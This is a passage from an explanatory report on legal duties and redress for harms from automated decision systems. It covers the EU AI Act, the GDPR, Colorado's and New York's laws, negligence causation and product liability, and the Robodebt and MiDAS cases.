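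This right still applies when a human is involved in the decision. If a recruiter rejects an applicant after seeing her low score, the applicant can ask what part the score played. An explanation won't reverse the rejection, but she could learn from it that the tool counted her parental leave as unemployment.

### The new European dates

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744). According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the duties for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027 and those for systems in regulated products on 2 August 2028. None of the eight main changes Orrick lists alters what Articles 26, 27 or 86 require.

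The date for Article 86 is less certain than the others. The postponement concerns the chapter on high-risk systems, which contains Articles 26 and 27, but Article 86 is in a later chapter. Going by the wording, Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed chapter. A deployer asked for an explanation before December 2027 will probably argue that none of its systems is high-risk yet.

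Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. Orrick explains that a stand-alone system placed on the EU market before 2 December 2027 becomes subject to the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. An employer that installs a CV tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without the Article 26 duties, as long as its design stays much the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified, but this deadline does not cover systems that private companies use to assess job applicants.

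Orrick attributes the delay partly to trouble with technical standards. This is a good reason to give developers more time, since they need to know how to demonstrate that a product complies. It is a weaker reason to let employers wait before telling applicants that software is scoring them, because employers can send that notice without the developer's instructions, even if they need those instructions to oversee the system properly.

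Parts of the EU AI Act already bind deployers. Since February 2025 it has banned them from using AI to infer the emotions of workers or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Since August 2026 they have had to label deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

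The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

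The word "solely" could let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve each score. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in *SCHUFA* (2023). A woman whom a bank had refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-scoring agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the details secret, arguing that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, responsibility would fall only on the bank, which could not explain the score as the agency could.

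The same reasoning could apply to a CV tool whose low scores nearly always lead to rejection, though it is less clear who would be responsible. SCHUFA ran its scoring business for itself, but a recruitment vendor often handles applicants' data on an employer's instructions, which would make the employer responsible.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check had rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of which of her data the system had used and how. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which decides how much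 the customer may see.

These rulings already give Europeans some of what Article 86 will provide. But they don't help a job applicant if a recruiter properly reads her file alongside an automated score, because that decision is not solely automated. Article 86 will matter most for people in her position.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations no longer need one of Article 22's three grounds for most fully automated decisions. They must still tell people about such a decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The stricter rule still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

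### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado came closest to writing a duty of care for AI into statute. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024, though he expressed reservations publicly. It required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful differences in treatment or effect based on race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics.

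The act also addressed the worry that nobody knows what reasonable care means. A deployer that ran a risk-management programme, carried out impact assessments and gave the required notices would be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

The act never took effect. In August 2025, after criticism from the AI industry, the state moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). In March 2026, a working group of industry experts, businesses and consumer advocates proposed a replacement. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the act on 9 April, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the suit two weeks later.

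The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It said the act forced companies to take race and sex into account in order to prevent unintended differences between groups, yet exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. No court ruled on the argument. American employment law has recognised claims over unintended disparities since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), so a court that accepted the argument in full would also have put much law outside AI in doubt.

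Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the official bill record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The lawsuit probably added urgency, but the working group had proposed dropping most of the old act before xAI sued.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
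| General duty | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Explanation after a refusal | Main reasons, the AI's part, and the type and source of data | The decision and the software's role, with more on request |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

### What Colorado will require from January

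Before using covered software in a consequential decision, a deployer must give clear notice, though a prominent public notice near the point of contact is enough. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision in plain language and explain the software's role and the person's rights. On request, the deployer must also name the software and its developer and list the types and sources of personal data used. It must keep records for three years.

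The applicant can then correct factual errors, such as a wrong employment date, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations", in the words of the Colorado General Assembly. She can also ask for review by a trained person who has authority to overturn the decision, looks at the available primary evidence and does not simply default to the software's output. These requirements guard against some common failures of human oversight, but the deployer has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

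The act has wide exemptions and would not clearly cover any of the four harms described at the start of the discussion of deployed systems. It exempts health insurers and hospitals from most of its requirements, which excludes nH Predict and the extra-care algorithm. It does not cover policing decisions. It does cover decisions about public benefits, but it excludes fraud-prevention technology, so a benefits office using a model like the Dutch one could argue that the act does not apply. The EU Act, by contrast, will clearly cover both benefits decisions and police face recognition.

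Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a deployer 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, though this grace period doesn't apply to knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need two-fifths of one extra employee. The act applies for only half of that year, and the department has other staff, but so small an addition seems unlikely to be enough to check every employer, landlord and lender in the state.

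### The draft rules

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. His office published a first draft in August and an interim draft on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) expected the final version only shortly before the start date.

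The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require deployers to give the principal reasons for a refusal, a duty that the legislature had removed and the new act doesn't mention. Citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. A bank that inferred from an applicant's address that she was unlikely to repay would have to tell her so. If a score was a main reason, the bank would have to tell her the score. A deployer that can't accurately explain how its software influenced the decision would be in breach, which could rule out some complex models. The requirement would help affected people a good deal, but it also exposes the rules to a claim that the attorney general has exceeded the authority the act grants.

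The draft also gives some content to "commercially reasonable". The deployer must weigh seven factors:

- the type of review required
- how much harm the decision does
- whether anyone can reverse that harm
- how much the primary evidence would add
- the deployer's size and capacity
- the cost and feasibility of the review
- whether qualified reviewers are available

The deployer must prove that a review would be unreasonable, and the draft presumes a review is reasonable when someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need. In one example, a landlord declines to renew a tenant's lease because of recorded violations, but the record omits that an investigation cleared her. A reviewer must look at her evidence. In another, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer need only check that the software worked and that the customer's credit score was too low.

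A job rejection falls between these. Suppose an employer rejects 1,980 applicants, a tenth of them ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes. The reviews would take 66 hours in total. A large company could hardly call that unreasonable, but a small one might.

Businesses object most to the test for whether software influenced a decision. The interim draft, as Crenshaw describes it, presumes influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the result was consistent with it. A deployer can rebut this, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw objects that agreement doesn't prove influence, since a careful recruiter will often reach the same conclusion as an accurate tool. That is true, but the deployer has the records of how the recruiter decided, and the applicant doesn't. If the presumption is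 wrong, the deployer mostly has to send a notice and offer a review.

CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warned before the first draft appeared that notices about routine matters would use up resources needed for serious cases such as dismissals. The act already excludes low-stakes decisions, which partly answers that objection. EPIC, a privacy group, said at the October hearing that many of the draft rules would still let deployers avoid responsibility.

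### Whether enforcement will start on time

The act does not make its 1 January start conditional on the attorney general's finishing the rules, although Davis Polk describe it that way. But StateScoop (2026) reported that in April the attorney general told the court hearing xAI's case that he did not intend to enforce the old act or any replacement until the rulemaking was over. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has since said that it will at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber complains that this promise is not binding, and wants a 12-month delay.

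The lawsuit could also resume. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred enforcement of the 2024 act until 14 days after a ruling on a request by xAI for a preliminary injunction. According to Proskauer (2026), a law firm, xAI has 28 days to file that request after the state adopts final rules for the 2024 act or for any law that replaces it. If Colorado adopted its rules on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January. However, the new act is harder to challenge because it has no duty to prevent unintended disparities, which was the centre of the Justice Department's complaint.

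California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California covers only software that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, so an employer whose recruiter reads each score must comply in Colorado but probably not in California. California also exempts smaller businesses unless they deal heavily in personal data. Where its rules apply, they often give people more protection than Colorado's. A business generally has to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it, although some hiring and admissions tools are exempt.

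### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year for differences by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool even if the audit finds large differences.

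For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for these documents as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such tool, and others could lawfully decide that theirs didn't count, because the city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement, overrides it or outweighs every other factor. The paper's title refers to the problem that an outsider can't tell these employers from ones that ignored the law.

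The city hardly checked for compliance either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the department responsible, which had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. Even if every call had been routed correctly, the department would have received few complaints, because applicants who get no notice have nothing obvious to complain about.

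New York let employers decide for themselves whether a tool mattered enough to be covered by the law, and few published anything. Colorado's draft would presume that a deployer's software is covered unless the deployer shows why it isn't. Crenshaw attacks this presumption, but the evidence from New York strengthens the case for it.

### A general duty or a list of steps

A general duty is attractive because it covers carelessness that legislators didn't anticipate. Colorado's new act doesn't require employers to test their tools, so an employer could send every required notice for years while using software that ranks people almost at random. A duty of reasonable care could prohibit that, and it would also adapt to AI agents and later technologies. But Colorado's 2024 duty covered only discrimination, so it would not have applied to most ordinary mistakes, such as a misread date.

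Businesses reply that they can't budget for compliance when the standard is "reasonable" care. A landlord with 30 flats doesn't know whether one test a year is enough, so she may pay for far more advice than she needs or stop using a tool that made fairer decisions than she did. Large companies can afford lawyers to advise them. Specific duties, such as delivering a notice within 30 days, are easier to follow and to check.

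The statutes don't remove vagueness, though. New York's duties were precise, but people argued instead about who was covered. In Colorado, people are similarly arguing over what "materially influence" and "commercially reasonable" mean.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 combines the two approaches for a different industry. It covers search engines and services where users share content, including some chatbots. In 2019 the government proposed a single statutory duty of care for these companies, but Parliament passed separate duties instead, such as assessing the risk of illegal content and taking proportionate measures against it. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice. Companies that follow the codes count as having complied, but they may use other measures if they can justify them. The first duties took effect in March 2025, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide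 revenue.

Codes make a broad duty predictable, and Ofcom can revise them without a new statute. But because following a code is enough to meet the duty, a company that knows of a danger the code omits has little legal reason to deal with it. Colorado's 2024 act, as written, handled this better. Its presumption was rebuttable, so the attorney general could still have shown that a company with complete paperwork had ignored an obvious risk.

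A general duty with a rebuttable presumption looks like the better design, at least for large deployers, with notice and correction required of all deployers. The evidence is thin, because Colorado repealed its version before anyone could see whether it reduced discrimination or mainly produced documents. New York's experience also suggests that the form of the duty may matter less than whether anyone checks compliance. Colorado's legislature budgeted for less than half of one staff position, while Ofcom has hundreds of people working on online safety.

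| Duty | Who benefits | Who enforces it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22: limits on fully automated decisions, with human intervention | People facing significant decisions, in the EU | Data protection authorities and courts | 25 May 2018 |
| New York City Local Law 144: yearly bias audit and notice | Candidates for jobs and promotions | The city's consumer and worker protection department | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |
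| UK Online Safety Act: assess and reduce risks from illegal content | Mainly users of online services | Ofcom | 17 March 2025 |
| Colorado 2024 act: reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | People facing consequential decisions | Attorney general | Never; repealed in May 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189: notice, explanation, correction, human review | People facing consequential decisions | Attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
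| California rules: notice, access, and opt-out or appeal | People facing significant decisions without human involvement | State privacy agency and attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act Article 26: instructions, oversight, monitoring, logs, notice | Workers and others affected by high-risk systems | Mostly national regulators | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
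| EU AI Act Article 27: impact assessment | People affected by public bodies, public services, lenders and some insurers | Mostly national regulators | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act Article 86: explanation | People facing significant decisions based on Annex III systems | Mostly national regulators | 2 August 2026 on its wording; probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

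## Can an affected person find out, prove the harm and get redress?

Regulators enforce most of the statutes that protect affected people, so someone who wants a decision about her reversed or her loss compensated usually has to act for herself. Suppose a woman in England with multiple sclerosis applies for a disability benefit that would pay for a carer. The agency's software misreads her form and scores her need too low, and an official refuses the application. Two months later, she falls while alone at home and breaks a hip. She can probably still get the benefit by appealing, but it is far harder to get compensation for the hip or make the agency repair its software.

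### Finding out that software played a part

An applicant's refusal letter may give no reason except that she doesn't meet the criteria. If she has no legal right to be notified, she could look for the agency in a public register of government AI systems, if there is one. An entry might list the scoring tool, its supplier and its purpose, but she couldn't learn from it whether the tool had scored her. Registers are more useful to a lawyer or journalist who hears the same complaint from many people and wants to know what connects them.

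*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) draws on 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. North Carolina has rules in force that show the state government which AI systems its agencies run, but its AI-specific procedures for challenging and correcting a decision are still only advisory. The state also directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the directive expressly creates no enforceable right, so a person who isn't notified has no remedy under it.

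The same has happened in United States federal policy. Agencies have had to list their uses of AI since December 2020. A 2024 memorandum added notice, a right to opt out, human review and appeal, but its replacement in April 2025 dropped the notice and the opt-out. Gaikwad and colleagues also cite a study that found Canada's federal register lets people see AI systems but not contest them. Because Gaikwad and colleagues assess governments by their written procedures, they can't say how many people get a decision corrected, and ordinary appeals may make up for some of the missing procedures.

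The woman in the example can appeal without knowing that software was involved. She would ask the agency to reconsider and then go to a tribunal, which is free and decides for itself whether she meets the criteria. But the tribunal can't compensate her for the fall or order the agency to test its software. Other people whose forms the software misread will stay refused unless they appeal too.

### Obtaining the records

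Data protection law lets an applicant ask for a copy of her personal data, normally free and within a month. The reply may include her score. It won't include the agency's test results or show how the software treated other applicants, and she would need that evidence to prove that the agency had been careless.

Organisations often resist handing over the evidence that an affected person needs. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged the formula that Idaho used to set their care budgets. The state claimed that the formula was a trade secret, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026). The plaintiffs therefore argued that Idaho had denied them a fair chance to contest cuts to their budgets, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required the state to replace the formula. Idaho still had not fully put the replacement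 in place by 2026, some fourteen years after the dispute began.

The outcome of a case can depend on records. When Arkansas let an algorithm set hours of home care, nearly half of the recipients had their hours cut substantially. Officials defended the algorithm as more objective than the nurses who had previously set the hours. The litigation revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy wrongly and had miscalculated the hours of hundreds of people, which no recipient could have discovered from her own file.

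Evidence may also disappear before anyone asks for it. The EU AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but people commonly have three years or more to sue. A claimant who takes eight months to learn that software was used in a decision about her may find that the deployer has lawfully deleted the log.

### The but-for test

A wrong score doesn't prove carelessness. The woman would need evidence that the agency skipped tests or ignored complaints, or that the official approved a score that plainly contradicted her form.

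A person who sues for negligence must also prove causation. Under the but-for test, she has to show that she would probably not have suffered the harm if the defendant had taken reasonable care. Suppose an agency carelessly failed to test its software on handwritten forms. The software misread a woman's form, the agency refused her a benefit that would have paid for a carer, and she later fell. She must show that a test would have revealed the fault, that the agency would have fixed it, that she would then have received the benefit, and that with a carer she would not have fallen.

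"Probably" means more than 50%, which can produce harsh results for groups. Suppose careless software refuses 1,000 people and careful software would have approved 400 of them, but nobody can tell which 400. Each person has a 40% chance of having been wronged, so all 1,000 claims fail. If the number were 600, all 1,000 could succeed. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a hospital was slow to diagnose a boy's hip injury, and prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability. Because that chance was below 50%, the House of Lords awarded him nothing for losing it.

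Benefit claimants mostly avoid this problem, because fixed criteria determine who qualifies and a court can work out the correct decision. The problem is much worse for a rejected job applicant, because no rule required the employer to hire her.

The woman has to show that a careful agency would have reached a different result. She doesn't have to explain why the software gave her a low score, so its opacity is less of an obstacle. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's view that expert experiments can sometimes fill gaps in the evidence. An expert could enter her form as the software misread it, enter it again correctly, and compare the scores. If the tool is a language model whose answers vary, the expert could run each form 1,000 times. Refusals in 900 runs with the misread form and 50 with the correct one would be strong evidence that the misreading changed the result. But the expert needs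 the same version of the model with the same settings, and the supplier may have replaced it.

### When the records are missing

If a defendant's own failings have left the claimant short of evidence, an English judge should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. The Court of Appeal held this in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where a seaman's widow sued his employer over his hearing loss. The employer had never measured the noise on its ships.

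The Taskforce thinks courts may do the same with AI. Mandagere gives the Taskforce's two examples: an application developer that should have made its system record certain inputs, and a professional who should have written down why an output was reliable. The approach helps only if the defendant had a duty to keep the record. An agency that deletes a log after the legally required retention period may have done nothing wrong. The claimant also needs some evidence of her own, which the judge can then view benevolently.

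### Several causes at once

The but-for test can let every defendant escape liability when several were careless. Suppose the woman needs 50 points to qualify and her true score is 55. The developer, the firm that scans the forms and the agency each make a careless error that takes off 3 points, leaving her with 46. Correcting any one error would raise her score only to 49. Each defendant can truthfully argue that she would have failed even without its error, although the three errors together kept her from qualifying.

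The alternative test is called material contribution to damage. It allows a claim against a party whose breach contributed materially to the harm, even if that breach was neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it. Mishcon de Reya explain that courts already use the test in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and that the Supreme Court recently endorsed it as a more general principle. The Taskforce saw "no reason in principle" why it couldn't apply to AI. The test wouldn't help if only one of the three had been careless, because it requires several wrongdoers.

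A more generous rule comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers had breathed asbestos while working for several careless employers and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer, but scientists couldn't tell whose asbestos had caused it. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce suggests that a court might relax the causation requirement in a similar way because AI is a "black box". I doubt this will happen often, because courts have rarely extended *Fairchild* beyond asbestos, and an expert can usually investigate the cause of a software error by rerunning the software, which isn't possible with a tumour.

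A defendant might also argue that an autonomous system's unexpected behaviour broke the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. The Taskforce compares such a system to a child, whose deliberate act usually doesn't break the chain. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, which represents injured people, was less confident in its February response to the draft, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). It warned that a court might treat behaviour a system had learned for itself as a new cause, which would leave the victim with nobody to sue.

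### Finding a claim that covers the loss

The woman may never reach these questions, because an English court would probably hold that the agency owed her no duty of care. *Rowley* is authority against a claim for the lost benefit. A claim for her broken hip would face the same difficulty, since English courts seldom hold a public body liable in negligence for failing to provide a benefit.

Other claims look more promising. She could seek judicial review, in which a court decides whether the agency acted lawfully. In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), four working mothers showed that it was irrational to treat two monthly pay packets as one month's income just because a payday had moved. They didn't have to prove negligence, but judicial review usually corrects a decision without compensating anyone. Equality law allows damages, including for hurt feelings, if the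 software put her at an unjustified disadvantage because of her disability.

Data protection law may suit an affected person's claim best. Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation a right to compensation, including for distress, and Britain has kept a similar right. This would cover a claim against an agency that held inaccurate data about the person or ignored the safeguards for automated decisions. The person must still prove the breach and the damage, and courts often award modest sums for distress.

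### The EU Product Liability Directive

People injured by a defective product have an easier route to compensation in the EU. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable, so a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Software counts as a product even if customers only use it through the cloud. Developers of AI systems count as manufacturers, according to the preamble of the directive's text from shortly before publication, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

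Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses a new tool to read scans, and the tool misses a patient's tumour. She must prove that the tool was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect harmed her. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them. The court can also make the manufacturer present technical evidence in a form she can understand.

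Several presumptions then reduce what she has to prove:

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
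| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these. The second row covers a tool that lacks a logging function required by law, so a manufacturer gains little by recording nothing. The last row was written with machine learning in mind, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI works to benefit from it. It will help a lot in countries where courts require something close to certainty, because the patient will have to show only that a defect was likely. It will help less in Ireland, where a claimant in an ordinary civil case already needs to show only that her account is more likely than not.

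The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It also covers money lost as a result, such as wages during an illness. Pure economic loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't count by themselves. If software wrongly denies a European a benefit, she therefore can't use the directive to recover the money. If she broke a hip because she had no carer, she would have a physical injury, but she would have to persuade a court that the benefits software was unsafe and not merely inaccurate.

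The directive makes manufacturers liable, along with importers and some others in the supply chain, so the hospital in Lyon is not normally a defendant under it. A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it builds a system for its own use, puts its name on one, or substantially modifies one and puts it into service. A hospital that only buys and uses a tool does none of these things. The patient can recover full compensation from the manufacturer even if the hospital was careless too, but a claim against the hospital depends on national law.

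This also limits the evidence she can get. The disclosure rules apply to the defendant, and national law governs requests to anyone else. If the manufacturer is the only defendant, the directive gives her no right to the hospital's logs or training records, which may show whether the tool failed or the staff ignored it.

English law is further behind. According to the law firm Clyde & Co, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 may cover a scanner with built-in AI but probably not a chatbot that a doctor consults. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing whether the act should cover software.

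### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 for claims that depend on fault, the usual basis for suing a deployer. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have eased the burden of proof, let courts obtain evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions. The draft would also have let courts order deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a deployer had ignored the instructions for using the system or fed it irrelevant data, a court could have presumed that this fault produced the harmful output.

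The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would probably drop the proposal because it foresaw no agreement among governments. It formally withdrew the proposal that October. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement followed a speech in Paris in which the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation, but that the proposal was already in trouble.

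For someone like the patient in Lyon, the withdrawal matters mainly if the hospital was at fault and the tool was sound. It matters more to people who lose money or suffer discrimination, because the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover those harms and the withdrawn proposal would have applied to any loss that national law already compensated. But the proposal would not have created a new duty of care, so a claimant who couldn't claim for a lost benefit under national law still couldn't have done so.

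### Paying for the case

If the woman's benefit is worth £4,500 a year and an expert charges £20,000 to test the software, the expert alone would cost more than four years of the benefit. In England the loser also usually pays most of the winner's legal costs. Injured claimants have some protection from that rule, but a person suing only over lost money generally has none.

Many English lawyers are paid for injury cases only if they win, so they choose cases they expect to win. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers argues that uncertainty about causation will make AI cases very risky for firms, and that claimants will struggle to find a lawyer. Its members earn their living from such claims, but the way they are paid supports the argument. The association adds that an injured person is unlikely to have access to the software before suing, when a lawyer has to decide whether to take the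 case. It also warns that people who use chatbots to run their own cases have cited invented precedents, and may have to pay large legal costs if they lose.

Claimants can share legal costs by suing as a group, which suits cases where software has repeated the same error. Group claims are harder to bring in England than in the United States or Australia. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users, partly because each would have had to prove damage individually.

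### Enforcement by an attorney general

A public authority can spare individuals the expense of proving harm. It can demand documents and act for people who never learned that software had scored them. Colorado took this approach when it gave its attorney general exclusive power to enforce its new act on automated decisions.

If a Colorado employer never tells an applicant that software ranked her, her only recourse under the act is to complain to the attorney general. If he pursues the complaint, the employer can usually avoid action by sending the missing notice within a 60-day grace period. The applicant will then know about the software but receive no money. From January 2028, the attorney general must publicly report each year how many actions he has brought and how many grace periods he has offered.

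An affected person can still sue under older discrimination laws, and complying with Colorado's new act is no defence to such a claim. A notice might help her bring one, because she would know which tool to ask about.

The main argument for barring private suits is that lawyers would bring class actions over missing notices even when nobody was harmed. That is a real risk, but a legislature could reduce it by letting people sue only when a breach contributed to a wrong decision. Public enforcement can also fail. Several European authorities fined Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Pi and colleagues report that the company has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside the authorities' jurisdiction. In Illinois, where a biometric privacy statute lets private parties sue, a court rejected a similar argument, and Clearview agreed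 in 2022 to stop selling its database to most private companies across the United States. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the European regulators, because an American court can more easily reach an American company.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two schemes that wrongly accused benefit claimants show how long redress can take. Both relied largely on fixed rules, so the claimants didn't have to explain a machine-learning model.

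Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began at full scale in 2016, compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their yearly income from tax records. It often spread the yearly figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned nothing while on benefits for the first half of the year, then worked for 13 fortnights at A$1,000 a fortnight. Her average would be A$500 a fortnight, so she would appear to have concealed income while on benefits. People in her position had to disprove the resulting debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

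In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging didn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped the scheme, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so few other people could have learned of the ruling. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the government reduced her debt to zero, which left her with little to dispute. It didn't concede in court that such a debt had no proper legal basis until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. A later class action settled without a ruling on whether the government owed recipients a duty of care. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". It had heard from mothers whose sons killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

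Michigan introduced MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The system flagged discrepancies and sent questionnaires, often to online accounts that people no longer checked, and could treat silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed sum, plus interest, and the state took money from wages and tax refunds. The state's own review later found that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. This suggests that staff caught many errors but missed many others.

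People who had lost money sued in 2015. Michigan's courts spent years deciding whether the plaintiffs had sued in time and whether they could claim damages from the state. In July 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could claim damages for breach of their constitutional right to fair procedure.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the harm | Unlawful debts against about 433,000 people | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings |
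| Money taken or returned | A$751 million taken from about 381,000 people; refunds began in 2020 | About US$21 million refunded by 2017 |
| Compensation | A$112 million, approved in 2021; a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 | US$20 million, agreed in 2022 |
| From launch to refunds | About 4 years | About 4 years |
| From launch to compensation | About 5 years, then 9 | About 9 years |

The first Australian settlement came to less than A$300 for each person who had paid, before legal costs. In both places, people proved the error fairly easily, then waited years for courts and governments to act on it. With a machine-learning system, people could face a dispute over proof as well as that delay.

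### How organisations respond to a challenge

Pi and colleagues looked for patterns in 43 disputes over AI. They searched the AI Incident Database for words such as "lawsuit", "petition" and "strike", added cases from two academic collections and the press, and narrowed 87 candidates to those in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. They sorted the organisations' responses into six tactics:

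- denying responsibility, for example by blaming a customer or the AI itself
- denying the harm or playing it down, as when Arkansas officials pointed to recipients whose hours had increased
- disputing people's right to bring a challenge, or the forum they chose
- defending the system as accurate, efficient or fair
- withholding information as a trade secret or under a confidentiality agreement
- making small concessions and delaying larger ones

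Robodebt fits the last of these well, since cancelling one woman's debt cost the government far less than a ruling against the scheme would have. But some responses on the list may be true. Pi and colleagues give the example of Detroit's police chief, who blamed Porcha Woodruff's arrest on poor investigative work rather than face recognition. The investigation was poor, and Detroit's later rules on arrests addressed that problem. The researchers acknowledge that blaming a human operator is sometimes valid.

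The study can't show how often challenges succeed, because it covers disputes that attracted publicity and the researchers stopped adding cases once new ones showed no new patterns. It is more useful for explaining why some disputes end quickly. Four ended in the year they began, including the one over the algorithm that set English school-leavers' exam grades in 2020. Students could see the harm at once, they knew who was responsible, and the government already had teachers' predicted grades to use instead. A benefits claimant usually has none of these advantages at the start.

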